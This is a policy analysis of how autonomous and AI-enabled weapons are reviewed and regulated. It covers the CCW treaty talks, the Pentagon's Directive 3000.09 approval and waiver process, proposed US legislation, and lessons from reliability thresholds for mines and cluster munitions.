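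A military may use an autonomous weapon in war after a review whose evidence, reasoning and conclusion all remain classified, whereas independent auditors have to check Utah's acne app. This secrecy is a serious weakness if governments want to rely on reviews to show that an AI weapon is safe enough.

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols include the ban on blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work.

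Many of these governments support a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. So does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to ban both autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain and those designed or used to target people directly. States could use other autonomous weapons only against certain types of target, for a limited time, in a limited area and where no civilians are present. A human would have to supervise them and be able to step in and switch them off.

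The ban on unpredictable weapons is conditional in effect, since it would no longer apply to a weapon that engineers had made predictable. Greater reliability would address only some of the reasons for the ban on targeting people. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk violating the law, for example by attacking soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A flawless system would recognize a surrender. But the ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups or terrorists would acquire them, and flawless target recognition could make those problems worse.

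The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A system could recognize the bus correctly and still be wrong to attack it, because the soldiers may have left.

Both additions would give weapons reviewers something definite to apply. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons that target people, a reviewer could reject Buchan's machine-gun vehicle without assessing its accuracy.

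#### The wording on reliability

The GGE repeatedly changed its draft language on how reliable an autonomous weapon should be. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers at an online consultation in January 2026 complained that the latest draft lacked language on predictability, traceability and reliability. A few also objected that the draft recommended legal reviews and testing instead of requiring them. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, asked for the missing language to be restored.

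According to the ICRC, the July draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The draft also called for testing in realistic and varied environments, and for the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable."

That phrase comes closer to a certification standard than anything in Article 36. But the ICRC's account mentions no numerical threshold or outside judge to settle what "adequately" means. Each state would presumably decide for itself, as it does now.

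Some delegations objected even to this wording. On September 3 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, acknowledged that they did not accept certain terms as agreed law or share an interpretation of them. These terms apparently included predictability and reliability. He kept the paragraph because many other delegations considered it important, and added clarifications, according to the session transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

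The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a later meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. France welcomed the report but listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified systems and the technical characteristics of tests. Reviewers of machine-learning weapons need guidance on these two subjects more than on most others.

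#### The decision of November 21, 2026

The report then went to the CCW's review conference in November. Before the conference opened, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

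They did not get a mandate to negotiate one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the US and Russia, prevented it. The conference instead gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument, and put off deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward." The ICRC said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

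The outcome is better for supporters of a treaty than another two years of open-ended discussion, because the experts now have to produce a text. But it does not ban any autonomous weapon, and the same governments can object again in 2028 because decisions require consensus.

### Why some states resist binding rules

Russia argues that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, and that nobody has given a convincing reason to add restrictions in advance. It also sees large advantages in autonomous weapons, including for compliance with those laws. It accepts that humans must keep control over how the weapons function but wants each state to choose the form of that control. Jurist reports that Russia insisted in an earlier paper that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests.

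The US preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. In earlier rounds of the talks, its delegation argued that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians. If that proves true, a badly drafted ban could lead to more deaths. It could, for example, prohibit Iron Dome, which protects towns from rockets but fires without final human approval. The ICRC's proposals could allow such a system because its targets are munitions.

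India worries about hindering legitimate research and stigmatizing a technology that is still changing quickly. It also points out that states face different security threats. A country with a hostile neighbor has reason to be cautious about giving up a weapon its neighbor may keep.

The claim that existing law is enough depends heavily on weapons reviews. The general rules of war do not mention neural networks, so someone has to work out how they apply to a particular system before soldiers use it. Few states are known to conduct these reviews, and those that do seldom share the results. Governments that oppose new prohibitions could strengthen their case considerably by publishing the standards their reviewers use, including how reliable a system has to be.

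Supporters of a treaty also have a way to start negotiations without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under Article 8 of the CCW, a state can propose a new protocol and, if a majority of the parties agree, a conference must meet to negotiate it. The protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and Russia and the United States probably would not join.

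## What must an autonomous weapon pass under Pentagon Directive 3000.09?

Without a treaty on autonomous weapons, the main American rules are in a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012, and the current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It binds the whole department, including the armed services. It is not a law, so the department can rewrite it, and President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026.

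The directive does not ban any weapon. It also does not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that never appears in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision. The revision added a flowchart, ethical principles and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

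An autonomous weapon must pass testing, a legal review and, unless it belongs to an exempt class, two rounds of approval by senior officials before it can enter service. If the officials refuse, the review flowchart ends at "Do not develop or field the system." This is a certification scheme, because the Pentagon may not use such a weapon until officials have approved that particular system.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

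Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive's glossary does not define this phrase.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defense bill, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service on what the directive requires. On her reading, people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it manually. A commander who studies a valley and sends a drone there to hunt tanks may therefore have exercised enough judgment, even though nobody chose the tank it destroyed.

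The directive leaves the "appropriate" level of human judgment flexible because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, while a drone operator may have an hour. But the text gives officials no way to settle a disagreement about what is appropriate. The requirement is more than a reliability rule, since it would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake. Still, it falls well short of requiring a human to make each decision to kill, as some people want.

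### Which weapons need senior approval?

A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. For example, a drone sent to destroy a particular formation of enemy tanks that an operator picked out on a screen is semi-autonomous. It would be autonomous if it were sent to destroy any tank of a certain model, because a model is not a specific group.

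Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior approval. Their software may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and rank them, as long as the operator selects the target. A frontier model that analyzes drone video could do all of this. The directive sets no minimum time for the operator's choice and does not require measuring how often operators reject suggestions, so a weapon could still count as semi-autonomous even if its operator approved almost every suggestion.

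Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior approval. The exemptions cover systems that a human operator supervises and that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, such as a gun that shoots down incoming missiles. They also cover operator-supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming. The exemptions apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so an automatic gun that guarded a base by shooting at people would need senior approval. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review.

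Other systems fall outside the directive, including mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. The cyber exclusion matters for frontier models because Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations. An AI agent that chose its own targets on an enemy's networks would not need approval under Directive 3000.09, even if it could shut down a power grid, though other Pentagon rules may apply.

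*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating these definitions while keeping their basic structure. An obvious candidate for an update is the distinction between selecting a target and approving a machine's suggestion, because so much depends on how a system is classified.

### Two reviews with three signatures each

The first review takes place before formal development, usually after engineers have a preliminary design. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. In 2026 Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic over its exclusions, held the research and engineering post. If Anthropic had given up those exclusions, he would have helped decide whether a new autonomous weapon built on Claude could enter formal development.

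At this stage the officials are mostly judging a design and a set of plans. They must verify that:

- the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment
- the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator
- the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and things that are not targets
- the design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures, including through protection against tampering and hacking
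- the developers have a plan for testing reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action
- the developers have a plan for following the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review

The second review comes before the weapon goes into operational use. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment signs in place of the research and engineering chief, and the other two officials sign again. They need evidence that the safeguards exist, trained operators can understand the controls, and somebody is monitoring for changes that could cause failures. The developers must also have shown that they can reprogram the system quickly if it does something unintended, and the lawyers must have finished their review.

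Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, officials must verify that the tests "assess" its reliability under realistic conditions, but the directive sets no minimum level of reliability. A responsible official would presumably reject a weapon that did badly, though the directive leaves that decision to the official.

A working group helps with both reviews. It includes lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military planners, all of them government employees. No outside body has a vote or a right to see the evidence.

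### What testers have to do

Section 3 of the directive sets testing requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Developers must verify that the hardware and software meet their specifications and validate that they serve their intended purpose. They must then test the weapon during development and again in realistic operations. The tests must account for "adaptive adversaries," meaning enemies who learn how the weapon works and change their behavior. Testers must also look for unanticipated behavior and check repeatedly that the weapon can survive cyberattacks.

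These requirements are demanding and account for distribution shift, so a weapon that recognized tanks only on a test range would not meet them.

After the first operational tests, developers must test any further change to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features, using automated tools such as simulations where feasible. They must also identify any new "operating states," the conditions a system can be in, such as searching or attacking. If an update changes how the system can move between these states, testers may have to repeat operational testing on the whole weapon.

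This approach suits conventional software, in which engineers can list the states and trace the paths between them. It is harder to apply to a frontier model. Engineers can list the states of the drone around the model, but they have no comparable list of the ways the model might interpret what it sees. An update could leave every listed state unchanged and still make the drone more likely to mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and testers would detect the change only by showing it enough buses.

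The directive also requires designers to use technologies that are appropriately "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel." Government lawyers in the Anthropic case described AI models as black boxes. If reviewers applied this requirement strictly, it could keep today's frontier models out of target selection regardless of their scores, but the word "appropriate" lets reviewers apply it loosely.

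### A drone whose model changes every month

Suppose the Pentagon approves a drone that hunts tanks in open desert. A vendor's frontier model selects targets from the camera images, and the vendor releases a new version every month. The reviewers expected the enemy to use camouflage nets and radio jamming.

A modified weapon needs both senior reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved weapon, so that the approval no longer covers it. The clause makes clear whether some updates to the drone need new reviews, but it is a poor guide for others.

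| Monthly update | What it changes | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer display for the operator | Interface | Probably not, though testers must check the safety features |
| Retraining on new pictures of the same tanks in the same desert | Model weights | Unclear |
| Replacement of the model with the vendor's next generation | Algorithms | Probably |
| Adding fuel trucks to the target list | Targets | Probably |
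| Adding enemy soldiers to the target list | Targets | Yes |
| Preparing the drone to work in cities | Environment | Yes |
| Retraining to recognize a new kind of decoy | Countermeasures | Probably, if the decoys are very different from what reviewers expected |

Retraining would be the most common update and is also the hardest to classify, because the directive does not specify whether new weights make a new algorithm. Weights are the numbers that the model learns in training. They determine what the drone attacks, though an engineer could say that the algorithm is the same when only the weights have changed. As with legal reviews, officials may have to test the new version to learn whether the change matters.

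The clause provides some protection against gradual change because the baseline for each version is the weapon that officials approved, not last month's version. Twelve small updates could therefore add up to a substantial difference even if none was substantial alone. For this to work, someone has to keep the approved version and test every new one against it.

The service that owns the drone makes the first judgment about whether an update is substantial. It can ask the working group for advice but does not have to. The directive tells officials to document a decision that a weapon belongs to an exempt class, but not a decision that an update is too small to need review, so an outsider might later struggle to find out who made that second decision and why.

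Sending every release through senior review would be impractical, since each would need two reviews and six approvals. The Pentagon could instead freeze the model. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not alter a deployed version of Claude, which suggests this is feasible. The test results would then still apply to the system in use. But a drone with a frozen model would miss later improvements, and an enemy would have longer to learn its weaknesses.

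Officials could also approve a range of updates in advance. The clause allows this because it requires a new review only when a change falls outside what they approved. For example, they might allow retraining on new images as long as the drone still passed a fixed set of tests and was used against the same tanks in the same desert. This would work only if the tests could catch harmful changes.

### The missing numbers

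The directive handles approved conditions of use fairly well. Officials approve a weapon for particular missions, environments and targets, and commanders must use it in ways consistent with its testing and certification.

The directive does much less well on the performance threshold. Paragraph 2.3.b makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the creation of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but the directive itself states none. It requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, without the confidence percentage and maximum failure rate that a statistician would specify.

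A general policy might reasonably leave out numerical thresholds. A single failure rate would make little sense for both a jammer and an armed drone, and the directive ties the standard of testing to the harm an unintended attack could do. Publishing thresholds might also help an enemy. The Pentagon may have set figures for individual weapons and classified them. But without a published figure, outsiders cannot tell a strict review from a lenient one.

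The directive's definition of failure leaves more room for judgment. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," not as never engaging targets. No military could accept a zero-risk rule, but what counts as acceptable depends on how much officials value speed. In his AI strategy memo of January 9, 2026, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," as Basumallik and colleagues report.

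In the 2026 defense act, Congress set broader testing requirements. The Pentagon must develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The act sets no performance thresholds either, as Basumallik and colleagues note. It counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and the researchers worry that some of the most powerful systems could have fewer users. An autonomous weapon with a small specialist crew might be one of them.

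### Who checks the testers?

The most independent check inside the Pentagon is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the services that develop and use the weapons. Under the directive, this office oversees standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for major programs, and evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met those standards. The office has a seat on the working group, but its director does not sign either review.

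The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though Congress may not agree. A cut of that size would be hard to reconcile with any plan to replace prohibitions with testing, because AI weapons that frequently change need more tests than weapons that stay the same.

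The public can check almost nothing about the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the process or would do so. The department was still disclosing little in June 2026, when DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) called it "largely unforthcoming" on the subject. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many weapons the reviewers have approved, or whether they have ever rejected one. Even if every weapon had passed, outsiders could not tell without records whether the weapons were excellent or the standards were low.

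### Waivers for urgent need

In cases of "urgent military need," any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The deputy secretary does not have to find that the weapon is reliable, and the directive puts no time limit on a waiver.

The waiver clause covers the senior reviews but not the legal review or the testing rules in Section 3, so it does not let the Pentagon field an untested weapon. But it removes the senior officials' check on whether the testing was good enough, at the time when commanders are in the greatest hurry. A serious argument for the clause is that troops under attack may die while they wait for signatures. Still, a certificate that officials can set aside under pressure offers less protection than its ordinary rules suggest.

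Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to provide more information. The 2024 defense act requires it to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The 2025 act added annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including those that received waivers. The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to notify the committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver, with its reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* also covers any successor directive, so replacing the current one would not end the duty. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

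Basumallik and colleagues point out that these rules don't require the Pentagon to notify Congress again if a waiver lasts longer than expected. They recommend updates on extended and open-ended waivers, which would be an easy way to stop an emergency exception from becoming permanent without Congress noticing. Congress also learns of a waiver only after the deputy secretary has granted it, possibly when the weapon is already in use.

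### The rewrite due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until about September 3, to update the directive. He also ordered annual reviews to keep up with changes in AI. As of early December, no replacement for the 2023 text appears to be public, though the Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it.

Annual reviews are a good idea for a policy that predates most military use of frontier models. Senator Ruben Gallego was worried about the short deadline and wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He added that an accident in an allied country might lead its government to restrict American bases or flights. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating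 a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by June 26. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, whether the Pentagon had studied enemies' plans to exploit accidents, and how it would balance speed against the risk of manipulation. He also asked what would protect civilians in host countries, whether allies had been briefed, and which staff were working to reduce civilian harm.

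These questions are useful, and the one about manipulation addresses a problem that ordinary accuracy tests can miss. But Gallego did not ask what failure rate the Pentagon would accept, or whether it had ever set the thresholds that paragraph 2.3.b calls for. Answers to those two questions would best show whether the directive works as a certificate.

### The Senate's plan to put the review into law

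The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write much of the directive into the 2027 defense bill. The committee reported its version, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), on June 15. It includes a section titled "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense." According to the Arms Control Association, the provisions largely follow a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

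The bill would codify the existing review process, so a defense secretary could no longer abolish it by issuing a new policy. It would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring that people be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, which could be difficult for a frontier model because its explanation of a choice may not match how it made that choice.

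A proposed repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses may be the most valuable part. Testers could use it to compare a weapon's test results with its record in service, the most important comparison for certification.

The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) overstates the proposed limits on weapons. The bill would prohibit AI from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment," which is essentially the directive's existing standard. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Senate draft does not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon could still grant them.

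The House version is looser. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the people who authorize, supervise and end each use of force. In July, three House members proposed a separate, stricter bill. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses of AI weapons and exempt missile defense, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). For the first five years, commanders would also have to confirm AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. That safeguard would then end whether or not the systems had become reliable. Tying its end to a test result would make more sense.

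Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's defense bill on July 14 in protest at the war with Iran (ABC News, *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war*, 2026). The House passed its own bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In December, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* still listed no compromise text. The committee's June version therefore remains the best guide to what the Senate might enact, though negotiators could change any of it.

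Unlike the rest of the Senate draft, one clause would categorically prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." Officials could not make an exception for a system that tested well unless Congress first changed the law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also proposed banning AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the committee left that out. AI could therefore still help choose targets, subject to whatever testing the Pentagon considered sufficient.

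## What happened when reliability thresholds competed with bans on mines and cluster munitions?

Directive 3000.09 sets no maximum failure rate, but governments have set such rates for two older weapons, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Both can kill civilians years after a battle, so engineers proposed making them self-destruct. Some governments wanted to permit weapons that self-destructed reliably enough. Others wanted a ban, and most countries eventually joined one, although the largest military powers did not.

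### Mines that expire

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person touches it or comes near. In 1996 the members of the CCW, the forum that now discusses autonomous weapons, tightened their rules on mines. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II, permits anti-personnel mines but limits how long they may stay dangerous. At least 90% of activated mines must self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs out, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 could remain unexploded after 30 days, and up to ten could still work after 120 days.

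These limits apply to every anti-personnel mine that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery. Other anti-personnel mines are generally allowed to last longer if soldiers fence, mark and monitor the minefield and clear it before they leave. An army is excused from those duties if it loses the area to an enemy attack, which is when a minefield is most likely to be unguarded. Governments could delay applying the limits to their existing mines for up to nine years.

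The protocol therefore has a precise performance threshold but lacks most other parts of a certificate. Mines must be "designed and constructed" to meet the limits, yet the text describes no test, sets no sample size and names no inspector. Governments report each year on their steps to meet the technical requirements. A country with a bad batch of timers could report compliance without anyone abroad discovering the fault.

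### Why the Ottawa Convention has no exception

Campaigners wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). They could not get one in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where every state had to agree. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they cannot join with reservations.

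The main argument against exempting self-destructing mines from the ban was that a timer limits how long a mine is dangerous but has no effect on whom it kills. Even if a mine will self-destruct exactly on schedule, until then a child can set it off as easily as a soldier can. Timers also fail, so people clearing a field have to treat every mine as live. An exemption would have been politically awkward too, because countries with advanced mines could have kept them while poorer countries were expected to give up their cheap ones.

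A perfect timer would have addressed the complaint about old minefields, but children could still have stepped on mines in new ones. Preventing that would have required a mine that could recognize civilians, and the 1996 limits did not measure this ability. Supporters of a threshold had chosen a failure that engineers could reduce, but people objected to other failures too.

Global Rift reports that 94 countries have since finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all. The number of states with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Governments would probably have cleared some of that land without a treaty, but it is hard to believe they would have destroyed 55 million usable mines.

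### The proposed exception for reliable cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, called submunitions or bomblets. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground as duds, which can still explode if somebody disturbs them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) reports that some manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2% to 5%, while mine clearance specialists often reported 10% to 30%.

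In 2007 Norway began negotiations outside the CCW on a treaty to ban cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians." Almost all participating countries were willing to ban the older types, but they disagreed about newer bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism. Britain proposed to exempt these, and others wanted to add a maximum failure rate, such as 1%. Much of the argument concerned the M85, an Israeli bomblet that many governments regarded as the most reliable of its kind.

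The M85 is a 292-gram submunition, and an artillery shell of the type Israel fired into Lebanon in 2006 carried 49 of them. Each is designed to explode on impact. If it doesn't, a slow-burning charge is meant to set it off a few seconds later.

### What the M85 did in Lebanon

In *M85* (2007), King, Dullum and Østern compared the M85 bomblet's test results with the unexploded M85s left in southern Lebanon. King was a former British bomb disposal officer, Dullum a Norwegian defense scientist and Østern an adviser at Norwegian People's Aid.

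| Source of the figure | M85 failure rate |
|---|---|
| British commanders' working assumption in Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| Test of British stocks in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% |
| Larger test of Norwegian stocks, 2006 | 1.11% |
| Three strike sites in Lebanon | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

Israel had not released data on how many shells it fired or where, so the researchers estimated the failure rate from the debris. They counted the duds at each site, including those that soldiers had already removed if someone could confirm where they had lain. They then estimated the number of shells from empty casings and other parts, and multiplied by 49, the number of submunitions in each shell. At the first site they counted 19 duds from at most four shells, which gives a failure rate of at least 9.6%. At the second, three shells had left 17 duds, and at the third, one shell had left six. They examined three more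 sites in detail but could conclude only that the rate was well above 1%.

The sample is small, at most eight shells. It is also biased, as the researchers acknowledge, because they learned of sites from reports of unexploded bomblets and would not have heard about a strike that left none. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study while Norway was leading the negotiations. These are reasons to doubt that the rate across Lebanon was exactly 10%, which the researchers did not claim, but they do little to make the 1% figure more plausible. If bomblets failed independently and only 1% of the time, about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds.

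The researchers also excluded 43 duds at the third site, which lowered their figures. These duds came from three shells that had opened too low or not at all, and were left out because the shells had failed rather than the bomblets. Counting them would have raised the dud rate there to 25%, and the distinction would not have mattered to a farmer using the land.

### Why the tests were misleading

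The Norwegian army fired 192 shells in the 2006 test, and 104 of their 9,408 bomblets failed. The test was very large and careful by the standards of such trials, but the bomblets fell on flat, hard gravel, which is ideal for an impact fuze. Nearly all of them exploded when they landed, so the test barely examined the self-destruct mechanism that was supposed to justify an exception. Only 35 of these mechanisms were needed, and nine of those failed. King and colleagues calculated that without the mechanism the overall failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

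The M85's failure rate also varied with the firing setting, which the average didn't show. With a smaller propellant charge, 0.92% of the bomblets failed, which would have met a 1% limit. With a larger charge, which fires the shell farther but also spins it faster and puts more strain on the bomblets, 1.47% failed.

Conditions in Lebanon were also fairly good for the weapon. The ground was mostly hard, and the Israeli crews were professionals who faced little return fire. The researchers expected worse results when frightened soldiers fired old stocks into mud or thick vegetation.

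Some governments and manufacturers used a narrower definition of failure. The M85's manufacturer cited a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counted only duds whose fuzes had armed. To test whether unarmed duds were harmless, Norwegian scientists put 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling and transport. Eighteen exploded, though the scientists had expected none to. In Lebanon, about half of the duds from shells that opened normally had armed, so the rate by the manufacturer's measure was about 5%, more than 80 times the claimed rate.

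Norway told other governments in 2004 that its 1% failure-rate limit would apply whatever the terrain or climate. After its own bomblets narrowly missed the limit in 2006, it extended a moratorium on using them. Austria also adopted a moratorium, and both countries argued against exempting self-destructing bomblets. King and colleagues published their findings before the final negotiations in Dublin in May 2008, and concluded that nobody could check compliance with a failure-rate limit.

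The study's influence is difficult to separate from that of the war, which had already drawn international criticism of cluster munitions. But the final treaty set no failure-rate threshold and banned the M85. Britain signed it, although it had proposed exempting self-destructing bomblets and had fired more than 100,000 M85s in Iraq.

### An exemption based on design

The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) exempts a weapon that would otherwise fall under the ban only if it has all of these features:

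- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
- each can detect and engage a single target
- each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it

An inspector can check the first two criteria by counting and weighing the submunitions, and the rest mostly from the design. No government has to prove how often the weapon fails. The M85 is far too light, comes 49 to a shell and cannot detect a target, so it fails the criteria regardless of its test results.

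The limit on the number of submunitions reduces the harm from failures that the designers did not foresee. A munition with nine submunitions and a 10% failure rate would leave about one dud on average. King and colleagues calculated that one full load from a common rocket launcher, with 12 rockets of 644 bomblets each, would leave 77 duds even at a 1% failure rate.

The exemption also addresses a second objection, that cluster munitions cause casualties "at the time of their use," as the treaty's preamble puts it, as well as later through duds. Even if every bomblet in an M85 shell worked, the explosions would spread across a circle up to 200 meters wide and hit whoever was there. Greater reliability would not protect those people, but a submunition that targets a single vehicle might.

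Negotiators accepted a design rule that governments could verify, although it was cruder than a reliability threshold. Because the treaty requires no test, a weapon could have all five features and still work badly. The rule also bans a weapon that leaves almost no duds if it contains ten submunitions instead of nine.

### The American 1% rule

The United States chose a reliability threshold instead of a ban. In June 2008, three weeks after the Dublin negotiations ended, the Pentagon ordered that any cluster munition it used after 2018 must leave less than 1% of its submunitions unexploded. The requirement was "unwaiverable," according to the Congressional Research Service. Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017) explains that it would have forced the armed forces to retire all but a "tiny fraction" of their stock.

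On November 30, 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan withdrew the requirement. His memo cited more capable adversaries and years of underinvestment in replacements. A department spokesman quoted in Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions* said giving up the existing stock would have created a "critical capability gap." The new policy allowed senior commanders, in extreme situations, to approve weapons that missed the standard. It still required new purchases to meet the 1% limit or have advanced safety features, but it set no deadline for replacing the old stock.

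The 2008 policy was a conditional ban with a numerical reliability threshold, a deadline and a clause against waivers, which is more than Directive 3000.09 offers. It failed because the Pentagon both needed the weapons and controlled the rule. When more reliable weapons were not ready in time, the Pentagon abandoned the policy and kept its existing stock.

The Pentagon had serious reasons. US officials had argued that without cluster munitions, armies would fire more massed artillery and rockets and probably destroy more infrastructure. If that is right, a ban could change how civilians are harmed without reducing the harm. Whether it would depends on what commanders would use instead, which a dud rate doesn't measure.

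In July 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine. Pentagon official Colin Kahl promised to send only shells with a dud rate below 2.35%, according to Popular Science's *The terrible history behind cluster munitions*. That was more than double the limit the Pentagon had once said could not be waived. The M85's record also gives good reason to doubt that any test figure predicts how many duds end up in Ukrainian fields. Particle News' *New Monitor report finds over 1200 civilian casualties from cluster munitions* counts at least seven American transfers by October 2024.

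### Countries that stayed out or left

The United States, Russia and China never joined either ban, and Israel, India and Pakistan also stayed out of the cluster munition treaty. Yet all six joined Amended Protocol II. The best argument for thresholds is that a weaker rule can bind countries that would reject a ban. The protocol did not stop Russia from using anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine, although it permits some uses.

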